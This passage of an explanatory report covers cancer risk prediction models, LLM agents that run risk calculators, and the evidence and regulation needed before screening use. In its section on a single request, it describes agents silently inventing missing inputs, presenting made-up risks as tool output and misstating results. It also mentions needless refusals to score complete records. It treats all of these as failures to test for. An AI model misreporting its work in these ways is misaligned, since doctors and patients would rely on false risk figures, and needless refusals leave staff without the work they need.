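Europa Press reports that PRE-Screen lets agents run the models systematically and consistently, and that agents with the tool did considerably better than agents without it. The article doesn't name the language models, describe the test cases or give any scores, so it is unclear whether the agents ranked patients better, gave more accurate percentages or both.

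According to TU Dresden's *Improving Individual Prevention* (2026), the team published its liver cancer models, their code and a web calculator, partly so that others could build the models into agent systems.

### How much a tool helps

Tools can make agents much more accurate on questions that have one right answer. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues on clinical calculations. Purpose-built calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT.

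Jakob Kather, who co-led the team's liver cancer study, also worked on an earlier agent for cancer treatment decisions. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* reports that GPT-4 gave 30.3% of the 109 statements expected in treatment plans for 20 patient cases when used alone, and 87.2% with tools and access to medical documents.

An agent that runs a risk model gets back only an estimate. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes an agent called Cedar, which predicts complications in young people with diabetes. When the researchers gave Cedar the best trained model's score for one outcome, abnormal blood fats, Cedar's AUROC did not change significantly. Cedar used good scores and mostly disregarded bad ones, but it sometimes relied too heavily on a noisy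 score.

PRE-Screen's advantage depends on what information the agents without it had. If they saw only a few blood results and had to estimate a 15-year risk, almost any trained model would have done better. A fair test would give agents with and without PRE-Screen the same LLM, records and instructions. It would also run the risk models without an agent, because an agent that only passes on a model's score can at best match the model.

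A tool can also give the same wrong answer every time. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 errors in the official programs for a widely used benchmark of 55 medical calculators. Some formulas had wrong coefficients, and typing errors silently set parts of other scores to zero. *AgentMD* describes a system that used LLMs to build over 2,000 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a sample of 100 of these calculators, about one in 12 tests failed.

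A correctly programmed risk calculator can still be inaccurate for the population it is used on. *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2023) describes connecting GPT-4 to heart disease calculators, including QRISK3. In UK Biobank, QRISK3 predicted nearly twice as many cases as occurred, and an agent using it there would consistently report those inflated risks.

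### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for a 58-year-old man's ten-year cancer risk, and the tool contains the small decision tree worked out by hand earlier. For people under 60, the tree gives a risk of 10% if the liver enzyme gamma-GT is above 60 units per litre and 2% otherwise. The man's latest result is 90, so the tree should return 10%.

The agent first has to find that result. The record may also contain a gamma-GT of 36 from six years ago, and an agent that picks the old value will report a risk of 2%. Diagnoses can be harder, because a letter may mention cirrhosis only to rule it out, or describe the liver cancer of the patient's father. Someone can find these errors by comparing the values and dates the agent used with the record.

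In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), 80 errors came from extracting the wrong information and 66 from calculators the system had generated. The extraction errors were most common where the LLM had to interpret the notes, for example to identify a diagnosis or work out when something happened. If an agent extracts each of 15 inputs correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 15 right for only 86% of patients.

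The agent may then have to convert units. Some European laboratories report gamma-GT in microkatals per litre, and in that unit the man's result is 1.5. If the agent enters 1.5 without converting it, the tree puts him in the low-risk group. The resulting 2% looks normal because a decision tree sorts any number, however absurd, into one of its groups.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) gives a similar example of an LLM treating 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre. For creatinine, a measure of kidney function, that would be about 88 times too high. A tool can catch such errors by requiring a unit with every number and rejecting impossible values, but this doesn't work if the wrong value is plausible. An American who has 20 standard drinks a week consumes about 35 British units of alcohol, so a model that expects British units would greatly underestimate their drinking if given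 the number 20.

If the record has no gamma-GT result, the agent may enter a typical value, such as 30, and report a risk of 2% without mentioning that the result was missing. *From Scores to Steps* lists this as a type of error. It can be found by checking the agent's call to the tool for numbers that aren't in the record. A better answer would be that the man's risk is 2% or 10%, depending on a blood test he hasn't had. Some risk models fill in missing values themselves, so the tool should also report which values it filled in.

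Next, the agent chooses a model and a prediction horizon. If the doctor asks only about "cancer", the agent must choose between a model for a composite outcome and separate models for each cancer. It might also present a 15-year risk as a five-year risk, which would be far too high. The doctor can notice this error only if the answer names the model and the horizon.

In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on choosing the right medical calculator. On a set of 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, answered 66.0% correctly, while two people averaged 79.5%. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a test of 23 models including the much stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, found that LLMs still had trouble choosing all the calculators they needed when a request was vague.

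The agent can also fail to call the tool. The LLMs in *MedMCP-Calc* often did not use the available tools for calculations. A risk that the LLM made up can look just like one that the tool calculated, so the doctor needs to see whether the agent called the tool. Imrie and colleagues built a system with a "source" function that showed whether GPT-4 had used a tool, which one and with what input.

Finally, the agent can misstate a correct output when it explains the result. For example, the scores from the team's liver cancer models aren't probabilities, but an agent could present a score of 0.62 as a 62% chance of liver cancer. To detect this error, someone has to compare the explanation with the tool's output and documentation.

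In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025), clinicians reviewed LLM explanations of calculated risks of death from heart failure. They generally found the explanations helpful, though some were too long, but they were dissatisfied with the advice about what might happen next.

Agents need to take particular care with questions about how a patient's risk could be changed. In one of Imrie's examples, GPT-4 reran QRISK3 with a lower blood pressure to show how a patient's risk would fall. This is reasonable for heart disease, because trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes. It is not reasonable for cancer models, because their inputs may predict cancer without causing it.

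### Estimating risk without a trained model

LLMs can sometimes rank patients by cancer risk almost as well as a trained model. *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the Truveta system, which, like the ESMO models, did well for liver and lung cancer. The system converts a patient's record into text in date order and splits it into sections. Agents read the sections in turn, updating a running summary and adding important events to a separate list so that early events don't get lost. A final agent uses the summary and the list to give a risk score from 1 to 10.

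The researchers did not train the system to predict cancer. They switched from one cancer to another by changing only the cancer's name in the instructions. For each of 15 cancers, they tested the system on 500 people who had developed the cancer and 500 who had not, matched by sex and ten-year age group. The records given to the agents ended one year before the diagnosis, or one year before a randomly chosen visit for people without the cancer. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for bowel cancer to 0.80 for liver cancer.

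For lung cancer, the researchers compared TrajOnco with other methods on the same 1,000 people. The figures for logistic regression and nearest neighbours, which predicts a patient's outcome from those of similar patients, come from *ASCO 2026*, a report by Zeng, Kim and colleagues (2026) posted on Truveta's website.

| Method | Patients used to develop it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | About 337,000 | 0.796 |
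| TrajOnco | None | 0.785 |
| One LLM agent reading the whole record | None | 0.765 |
| Logistic regression | About 337,000 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours | About 337,000 | 0.58 |

By a rough calculation, the margin of error for TrajOnco's AUROC is ±0.03, so its slightly lower score than XGBoost's could be due to chance. TrajOnco used GPT-4.1-mini, a small LLM, and replacing it with GPT-5 did not improve the results much.

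Matching makes it harder to rank people by risk because those with and without cancer are about the same age. When Zeng and colleagues tested TrajOnco on 500 lung cancer patients and 125,000 unmatched people without lung cancer, the AUROC rose to 0.871, probably because the system could now use age to distinguish the two groups. The ESMO team's AUROC of 0.83 is probably also higher because of age differences, so it isn't comparable with TrajOnco's matched results.

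A matched test also hides the number of false alarms, because half the people in it have cancer. *Zero-Shot Lung Cancer Risk Prediction from Longitudinal Electronic Health Records*, by Zeng, Kim and colleagues, reports results for the unmatched group, where the system found 77.2% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the people without cancer. It found 386 cancers and raised about 21,900 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 1.7%. The same rates would give 82% in a group with equal numbers of people with and without cancer.

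The one-year horizon makes the task easier, as it did for Oncoformer. When the researchers varied the time between prediction and diagnosis from six months to five years, shorter gaps generally gave better results. For bowel cancer, the system did much better six months before diagnosis than a year before. TrajOnco therefore provides little evidence that an LLM could predict cancer 15 years ahead.

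People with cancer also had longer records, typically about 4 to 5.5 years, versus 2.3 to 3 years for people without cancer. An LLM might give higher scores simply because a record describes more visits and illnesses. The researchers checked this for lung cancer by grouping people by how often they had seen a doctor. The AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 in every group, so frequent visits alone don't explain the lung cancer result.

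Two reviewers checked 113 events that TrajOnco had extracted from the records of 30 patients and found 102 correct. Some errors were about timing, such as describing an old finding as new. In another case, the system called a glucose test "fasting" although the record did not mention fasting. An agent that passes facts to a risk model could make the same errors, and a wrong date or diagnosis could change the score.

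TrajOnco took an average of 48.5 seconds per patient. Scoring 100,000 patients one at a time for a single cancer would take 56 days, while a random forest could do it in minutes. A hospital that has a well-tested risk model for its patients should use it, mainly because it is faster and more repeatable than an LLM. An LLM's own estimate is more useful where nobody has trained a suitable model, provided the hospital tests it just as carefully.

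### Choosing a model for each group of patients

An agent could also choose the model that works best for patients like the one being assessed. Qu, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction*, tried this with eight lung cancer models that use information from chest scans. Their system compares a patient's details and scan with those of earlier patients from nine groups to find the closest group. An LLM then names the model to use for that group.

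The choice of model can make a large difference. One model, DLI, had an AUROC of 0.94 among patients from Denver with lung nodules, but only 0.51, barely better than chance, in a screening programme at Vanderbilt University. Another model, DLS, scored about 0.81 in both groups.

The system identified the correct group for 749 of 1,123 test patients, or 66.7%. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because one of the nine groups is a subset of another. If confusing those two groups doesn't count as an error, the figure rises to 91%. But the system identified the correct group for only 3 of the 31 patients from Pittsburgh. The models it chose for those 31 patients still had a perfect AUROC of 1.000, which shows that an AUROC can be very unreliable with so few patients.

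The LLM contributed little, since an ordinary program could look up the best model in a table once the search has found the group. PRE-Screen could also use fixed rules for many choices. For example, a rule could block the use of a UK Biobank model for a 25-year-old, because UK Biobank had no participants that young.

### What a hospital should test

A hospital should first check whether it needs an agent. If its database holds blood results and diagnoses as coded entries, an ordinary program can send them to the risk model. Kather suggested linking the liver cancer models directly to patient records in this way. An agent is more useful when important facts appear only in doctors' letters, or when a doctor wants to ask questions about the result.

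To test repeatability, the hospital can run the same records ten times, changing the order of the documents and the wording of the request. If the final score changes, the agent has extracted different values, chosen another model or altered the output. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the LLM. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), the benefit of tools varied considerably between LLMs, and some weaker ones did worse with tools than without.

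To test extraction, staff have to read a sample of records and write down the correct values, units and dates to compare with the agent's. The sample should come from the hospital's own patients. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), a test with 2,268 cases and 77 calculators, uses fairly clean text, whereas real records contain scanning errors, misspellings and unusual abbreviations. Even if the agent makes no mistakes in 300 records, its true error rate could still be about 1%.

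Staff can also change one fact in a copy of a record and check that the new value reaches the risk model. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes tests of whether LLMs change their answers when facts in a patient's chart change. In one group of tests, five of six LLMs did better when they used a tool to look up parts of the chart, but the best scored only 27%. GPT-5.4 retrieved the same information as the others but scored 5% with or without the tool, which suggests that an agent can find the right fact and still not use it.

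The hospital should then delete an essential input, such as smoking status, and check that the agent asks for it instead of making up a value. It should also test how the agent handles an impossible blood result and a patient outside the model's age range. Staff should count how often the agent refuses to score a complete record, since too many needless refusals would make it useless.

Finally, the system should log every call to the risk model, including the model's version, the output, and each input with its unit, date and place in the patient's record. If staff discover months later that the agent has been misreading gamma-GT units, they can find the affected patients and recalculate their scores.

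## Showing that using the models helps patients

A hospital could have a perfectly calibrated risk model and an agent that runs it without errors, and still not help any patients. The score helps only if a doctor acts on it, the patient goes for the test, the test finds the cancer earlier than symptoms would have, and earlier treatment improves the patient's outcome. The programme loses some people at each step.

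The invented example with 100,000 people shows how losses at each step reduce the benefit. The model flags 10,000 people, 600 of whom will develop the cancer within 15 years. Suppose 300 of those 600 would die of it. Doctors act on 80% of the high scores, 70% of the patients they contact accept testing, the tests find half of the deadly cancers early, and earlier treatment saves 30% of those patients. Multiplying the four percentages gives 8.4%, so the programme prevents about 25 of the 300 deaths. If a better model flagged 660 future cancers instead of 600, the programme would prevent about 28 deaths. With the original model, it would prevent about 32 if 90% of the contacted patients accepted testing instead of 70%.

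Nobody has measured any of these steps for the ESMO models. Ceballos reports that researchers still have to find out whether the approach leads to earlier diagnoses and better results for patients.

### Why survival after diagnosis is a poor measure

Suppose a man has a lung tumour that would make him cough at 67 and kill him at 70. If doctors diagnose it when he coughs, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a scan finds it when he is 64 but treatment doesn't help, he still dies at 70, six years after diagnosis. The three extra years are called lead time, and mistaking them for a longer life is lead-time bias. If every patient were like him, earlier diagnosis would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without lengthening anyone's life.

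Screening also finds a disproportionate number of slow-growing tumours, because they stay detectable for years before they cause symptoms. Patients with such tumours tend to live longer whatever doctors do. Overdiagnosis raises the survival rate further. If 400 of 1,000 cancer patients are alive after five years, the survival rate is 40%. Adding 200 survivors with harmless tumours raises it to 50%, although the number of deaths is still 600.

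These effects probably explain part of the large gap in five-year survival between pancreatic cancers found early and those found late. To avoid this, researchers randomly assign people to be screened or not, then count deaths from the cancer among everyone in each group, starting on the day of assignment. Diagnosing a cancer earlier doesn't by itself change that count. Researchers also need to record complications and quality of life, since an early diagnosis can spare a patient harsh treatment even if it doesn't prolong life.

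### From old records to a randomised trial

Researchers usually build up the evidence in steps, because a large trial is too expensive for a model that may fail on ordinary hospital data.

| Step | Question | What researchers measure | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Would the model have predicted cancers in existing records? | AUROC, calibration, share of people flagged | At least 200 cases of each cancer |
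| Silent running | Does the model work on a clinic's live records? | Missing inputs, share flagged, later diagnoses | All patients of one or more hospitals, for months or years |
| Prospective study | What happens when doctors act on the scores? | Attendance, cancers found and their stage, complications | Thousands to tens of thousands of people |
| Randomised trial | Are patients better off than without the scores? | Late-stage cancers, deaths, quality of life, harms | Tens to hundreds of thousands of people |

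The ESMO study is at the first step. Ceballos describes it as a retrospective analysis of existing data that needs follow-up with prospective research. The tests in Scotland, Wales, the United States and Japan were also retrospective, because they used records of people whose outcomes were already known.

In silent running, a hospital calculates scores for its current patients but does not show them to anyone. This reveals practical problems that do not appear in a cleaned research database, such as blood results that arrive late or in a different unit. If a threshold chosen to flag 10% of patients flags 18%, the hospital knows within days that its patients or its data differ from those used to build the model. Checking the predictions against actual diagnoses takes much longer. With 1,000 cancers expected among 100,000 people over 15 years, a hospital would see about 67 a year and need three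 years to reach 200.

Silent running also gives the cleanest check of calibration in a real clinic. Once doctors act on the scores, they may cure a flagged patient's hepatitis C and so prevent a liver cancer that would otherwise have developed. The model's predicted risks will then look too high, even if they were correct before doctors intervened.

In a prospective study, doctors do act on the scores, and researchers record what follows. BARCODE1, the British prostate screening trial, was one such study. Another tested Galleri, a blood test from the American company Grail that looks for DNA shed by many types of tumour. Mogensen reports in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle* that it detected signs of cancer in 287 of more than 35,000 participants, and that doctors later diagnosed cancer in about 60% of the 287. In about 91% of cases, the test correctly predicted where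 the cancer had started. These figures are useful for planning scans and staff, but without a comparison group they can't show whether any of the roughly 170 patients with cancer lived longer because of the test.

A randomised trial can show this, but it needs very many people. For the example above, the table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction in deaths at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that researchers follow everyone for 15 years.

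| People randomised | Die of the cancer without testing | Die of it with testing | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those flagged, if testing prevents a fifth of deaths | 3.0% | 2.4% | 23,000 |
| Only those flagged, if testing prevents 8.4% of deaths | 3.0% | 2.75% | 138,000 |
| Everyone, if testing prevents a fifth of deaths among those flagged | 0.50% | 0.44% | 407,000 |

Randomising only flagged people makes the trial much smaller, although researchers would have to score about 230,000 people to find 23,000 with high scores. The larger design has the advantage of including people with low scores. If some of them ignored symptoms because they felt reassured, only that trial would detect the harm.

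Few health services would wait 15 years for an answer, so researchers often measure late-stage diagnoses, which can be counted sooner than deaths. They then assume that fewer late-stage diagnoses will mean fewer deaths.

### Two trials of risk-based screening

WISDOM, an American trial, tested whether doctors could use a woman's risk of breast cancer to decide how often to screen her. The researchers randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to risk-based screening or a yearly mammogram. To estimate risk in the first group, they combined a standard risk model with a polygenic score and a test for harmful variants in nine genes. They offered the women at highest risk a mammogram and an MRI scan each year, six months apart. Women at somewhat raised risk had yearly mammograms, most others had one every two years, and women in their forties at low risk could delay screening.

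The trial's two main goals were to show that risk-based screening didn't lead to more cancers at stage IIB or later and that it reduced biopsies. The results, published in December 2025, met the first goal. The risk-based group had about 30 such cancers per 100,000 women a year, compared with 48 in the group screened yearly, though the difference could be due to chance. But the risk-based group did not have fewer biopsies. WISDOM is therefore good evidence that many women can safely have fewer mammograms, at least over the trial's roughly five years, but much weaker evidence that risk-based screening spares women unnecessary procedures.

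A similar trial would suit the ESMO lung cancer models, because some countries already screen people for lung cancer and researchers could compare two ways of choosing whom to screen. For a cancer without a screening programme, a trial would have to show that patients did better with the new tests than without them, not just no worse, because the tests would add costs and complications.

ProGRESS is a trial of risk-based prostate screening among American veterans. The researchers aim to enrol 5,000 men aged 55 to 69 and randomly assign them to usual care or to a screening plan based on a polygenic score, family history and genetic ancestry. They want to know whether the plan can find more of the dangerous cancers in high-risk men and spare low-risk men needless biopsies.

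ProGRESS is too small to show an effect on deaths. In a large European trial, inviting men for PSA tests prevented about one prostate cancer death per 456 men over 23 years. At that rate, inviting 2,500 men, half the number in ProGRESS, would prevent five or six deaths compared with no screening. The difference between two ways of screening would probably be even smaller.

### The NHS-Galleri trial

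NHS-Galleri shows that proving benefit can be hard even with a very large trial. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that about 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 took part in eight regions of England. All gave blood when they joined and were asked to do so again 12 and 24 months later, but the researchers ran the Galleri test on the blood of only half. Everyone could also attend the usual screening programmes. Attendance was high, at over 91% for the second blood sample and 88% for the third, according to *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

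The researchers hoped the test would reduce diagnoses at stage III or IV by 20% across 12 types of cancer chosen in advance. Stage IV usually means the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. The trial missed its main goal, as the tested group had 3% more stage III and IV cancers than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Stage IV cancers alone were 14% less common in the tested group, but Levin-Scherz reports that this difference was not statistically significant either. In a statement from the NHS-Galleri team, the trial's co-leader, Charles Swanton, said that stage IV cancers fell by more than 20% and that the effect grew by the third year. The two figures may cover different years or sets of cancers. The 14% figure is safer to rely on because it matches the published results.

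The two results on stage are compatible. If the test finds a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV, the number of stage IV cancers falls, but the combined number of stage III and IV cancers stays the same. The patient may well benefit, because doctors can cure some stage III cancers, but the earlier diagnosis would not change the trial's main outcome.

The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives counts for all types of cancer, which show what else the test changed. The last row is calculated from the first two.

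| Cancers | Tested group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All diagnoses | 3,637 | 3,400 |
| Found by screening | 1,173 | 290 |
| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 |

Screening found 883 more cancers in the tested group than in the control group, while doctors found 646 fewer in other ways, such as after symptoms. Most of the extra cancers found by screening would therefore probably have come to light during the trial anyway. The remaining 237 could be overdiagnosed or could have appeared later. Longer follow-up can help to separate the two. If the control group's total catches up, the test found those cancers early, but if the gap persists, many of them would probably never have caused trouble.

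Fewer late-stage cancers would not guarantee fewer deaths. In the British ovarian screening trial mentioned earlier, of more than 200,000 women, one method reduced stage IV diagnoses by about a quarter but did not measurably reduce deaths. Some tumours may be so aggressive that finding them slightly earlier makes no difference. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* raises the same concern about basing screening policy on stage and only three years of follow-up. The NHS-Galleri researchers are still following the participants to compare deaths and costs.

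Levin-Scherz quotes an editorial, published with the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was "an unambiguous 'no.'" The British government is still testing the general idea. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026), a November press release, announced a further trial with tens of thousands of patients.

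### The American vote on Galleri

On 23 September 2026, the day after the NHS-Galleri results appeared, a panel of ten outside experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve Galleri. Mogensen reports that they agreed unanimously that the test was safe, voted six to four that it was effective, and voted seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) quotes one member who voted yes, the surgeon Victor van Berkel, as calling that vote perhaps "a hopeful rather than an accurate one". The FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, and ABC News reported that it was expected to make a final decision within a few months.

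The panel objected to describing the test as "early detection" because Grail had not shown that it was effective for that purpose. It was less accurate for early-stage cancers, which doctors can treat most successfully. Grail also had no data showing that screening with the test reduced cancer deaths. The FDA's chief reviewer pointed out that the test missed two of every three cancers diagnosed over the following year, so many people with cancer were falsely reassured. The panel wanted doctors to tell patients that a negative result doesn't rule out cancer and that they should continue ordinary screening.

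The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision. Approval would therefore not mean that the test saves lives, though patients could easily assume that it did. Approval could also lead Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and private insurers to pay for the test. Americans who want it now typically pay at least $700 themselves.

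The panel also did not settle who should have the test. Colin Pritchard, a cancer researcher at the University of Washington, told Mogensen that it might benefit people at high risk but could harm people at low risk by leading to unnecessary scans and biopsies. The ESMO models could help with this choice. In NHS-Galleri, the test was positive in about a third of people with cancer and in fewer than 0.5% of people without it. If the false alarm rate is 0.4% and 1% of the people tested have cancer, about 45% of positive results are correct. If a risk model selects a group in which 3% have cancer, about 72% are correct.

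Better selection would reduce false alarms for each cancer found, but the test would still miss two-thirds of the cancers in the selected group and all the cancers in people who weren't selected. Researchers also wouldn't know whether the patients whose cancers it found lived longer. They would have to test the risk model and the blood test together in a trial.

### What the reporting and appraisal guides require

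TRIPOD+AI, the checklist for studies of prediction models, has 27 main items and a shorter list for abstracts. It sets out what researchers should report but doesn't assess the quality of their work. The table compares some of its main requirements with what the news accounts contain.

| Requirement | ESMO study, from the news accounts |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from and how many people they cover | Reported |
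| Number of people with the outcome | 57,055 cancers in total, no figures for each cancer |
| A clear definition of the outcome | The 20 cancers and those in the composite are not listed |
| The inputs and how researchers measured them | Only broad types, such as blood tests |
| The type of model and how researchers built it | Only "machine learning" |
| How researchers handled missing data | Not reported |
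| Performance, with margins of error | One AUROC, without a margin |
| Calibration | Not reported |
| Performance in different groups of people | Not reported |
| Access to the code and the models | Not reported |

On the evidence so far, the study meets the first requirement and partly meets several others. Counting the rest as failures would be unfair, because journalists may have left out details the team presented in Madrid. The same gaps would be serious in a full journal paper.

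PROBAST+AI is a guide for judging whether a prediction study is likely to be biased and whether its results apply to the patients of interest. Reviewers answer questions about the participants and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. The ESMO study should do fairly well on the participants and data and on the inputs, because its main data come from UK Biobank, which followed people over time and took their blood samples before anyone knew who would develop cancer. A reviewer would still worry about how well results from UK Biobank's relatively healthy volunteers apply to ordinary patients.

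The news accounts don't give enough information to judge the outcome or the analysis, so the right PROBAST+AI rating for both is "unclear".

Even a study that satisfied both guides would show only that a model predicts well. The later steps have separate guides, including DECIDE-AI for early use in clinics and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials.

### What regulators would ask for

Anyone selling the ESMO models for patient care would normally have to satisfy medical device regulators. The rules depend largely on the intended purpose the maker declares. A program sold for research needs much less proof than one sold for choosing which patients to scan.

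The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to predict disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. But the ESMO models rely heavily on blood tests, so they might instead fall under the regulation for laboratory diagnostics, which puts products for cancer screening in class C, the second highest of four. Under either regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body would have to assess the product before it went on sale. The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

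The maker would have to show that the inputs have an established link with the disease, that the software calculates its output reliably, and that it performs well in the patients it is meant for. Good retrospective data could provide much of this evidence. The rules don't generally require a randomised trial showing that patients live longer.

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA regulation, provided a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A short formula with five inputs might qualify, but a forest of many decision trees with dozens of inputs would be less likely to, because a doctor can't easily check why it gave a particular score. If the FDA did regulate the models, it would probably put them in its middle risk class. The maker would have to show that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on the market or, if there is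 none, that they are reasonably safe and effective for their stated use. Galleri is going through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, and even that route doesn't require evidence of fewer deaths.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies rules based on older EU directives. These rules can place some software that estimates risk in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products, although the MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. The standard for national screening programmes is much stricter. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on them, asks for high-quality randomised trials showing that screening reduces deaths or illness. A British hospital could therefore legally buy the models many years before the committee had the evidence to recommend a screening programme based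 on them.
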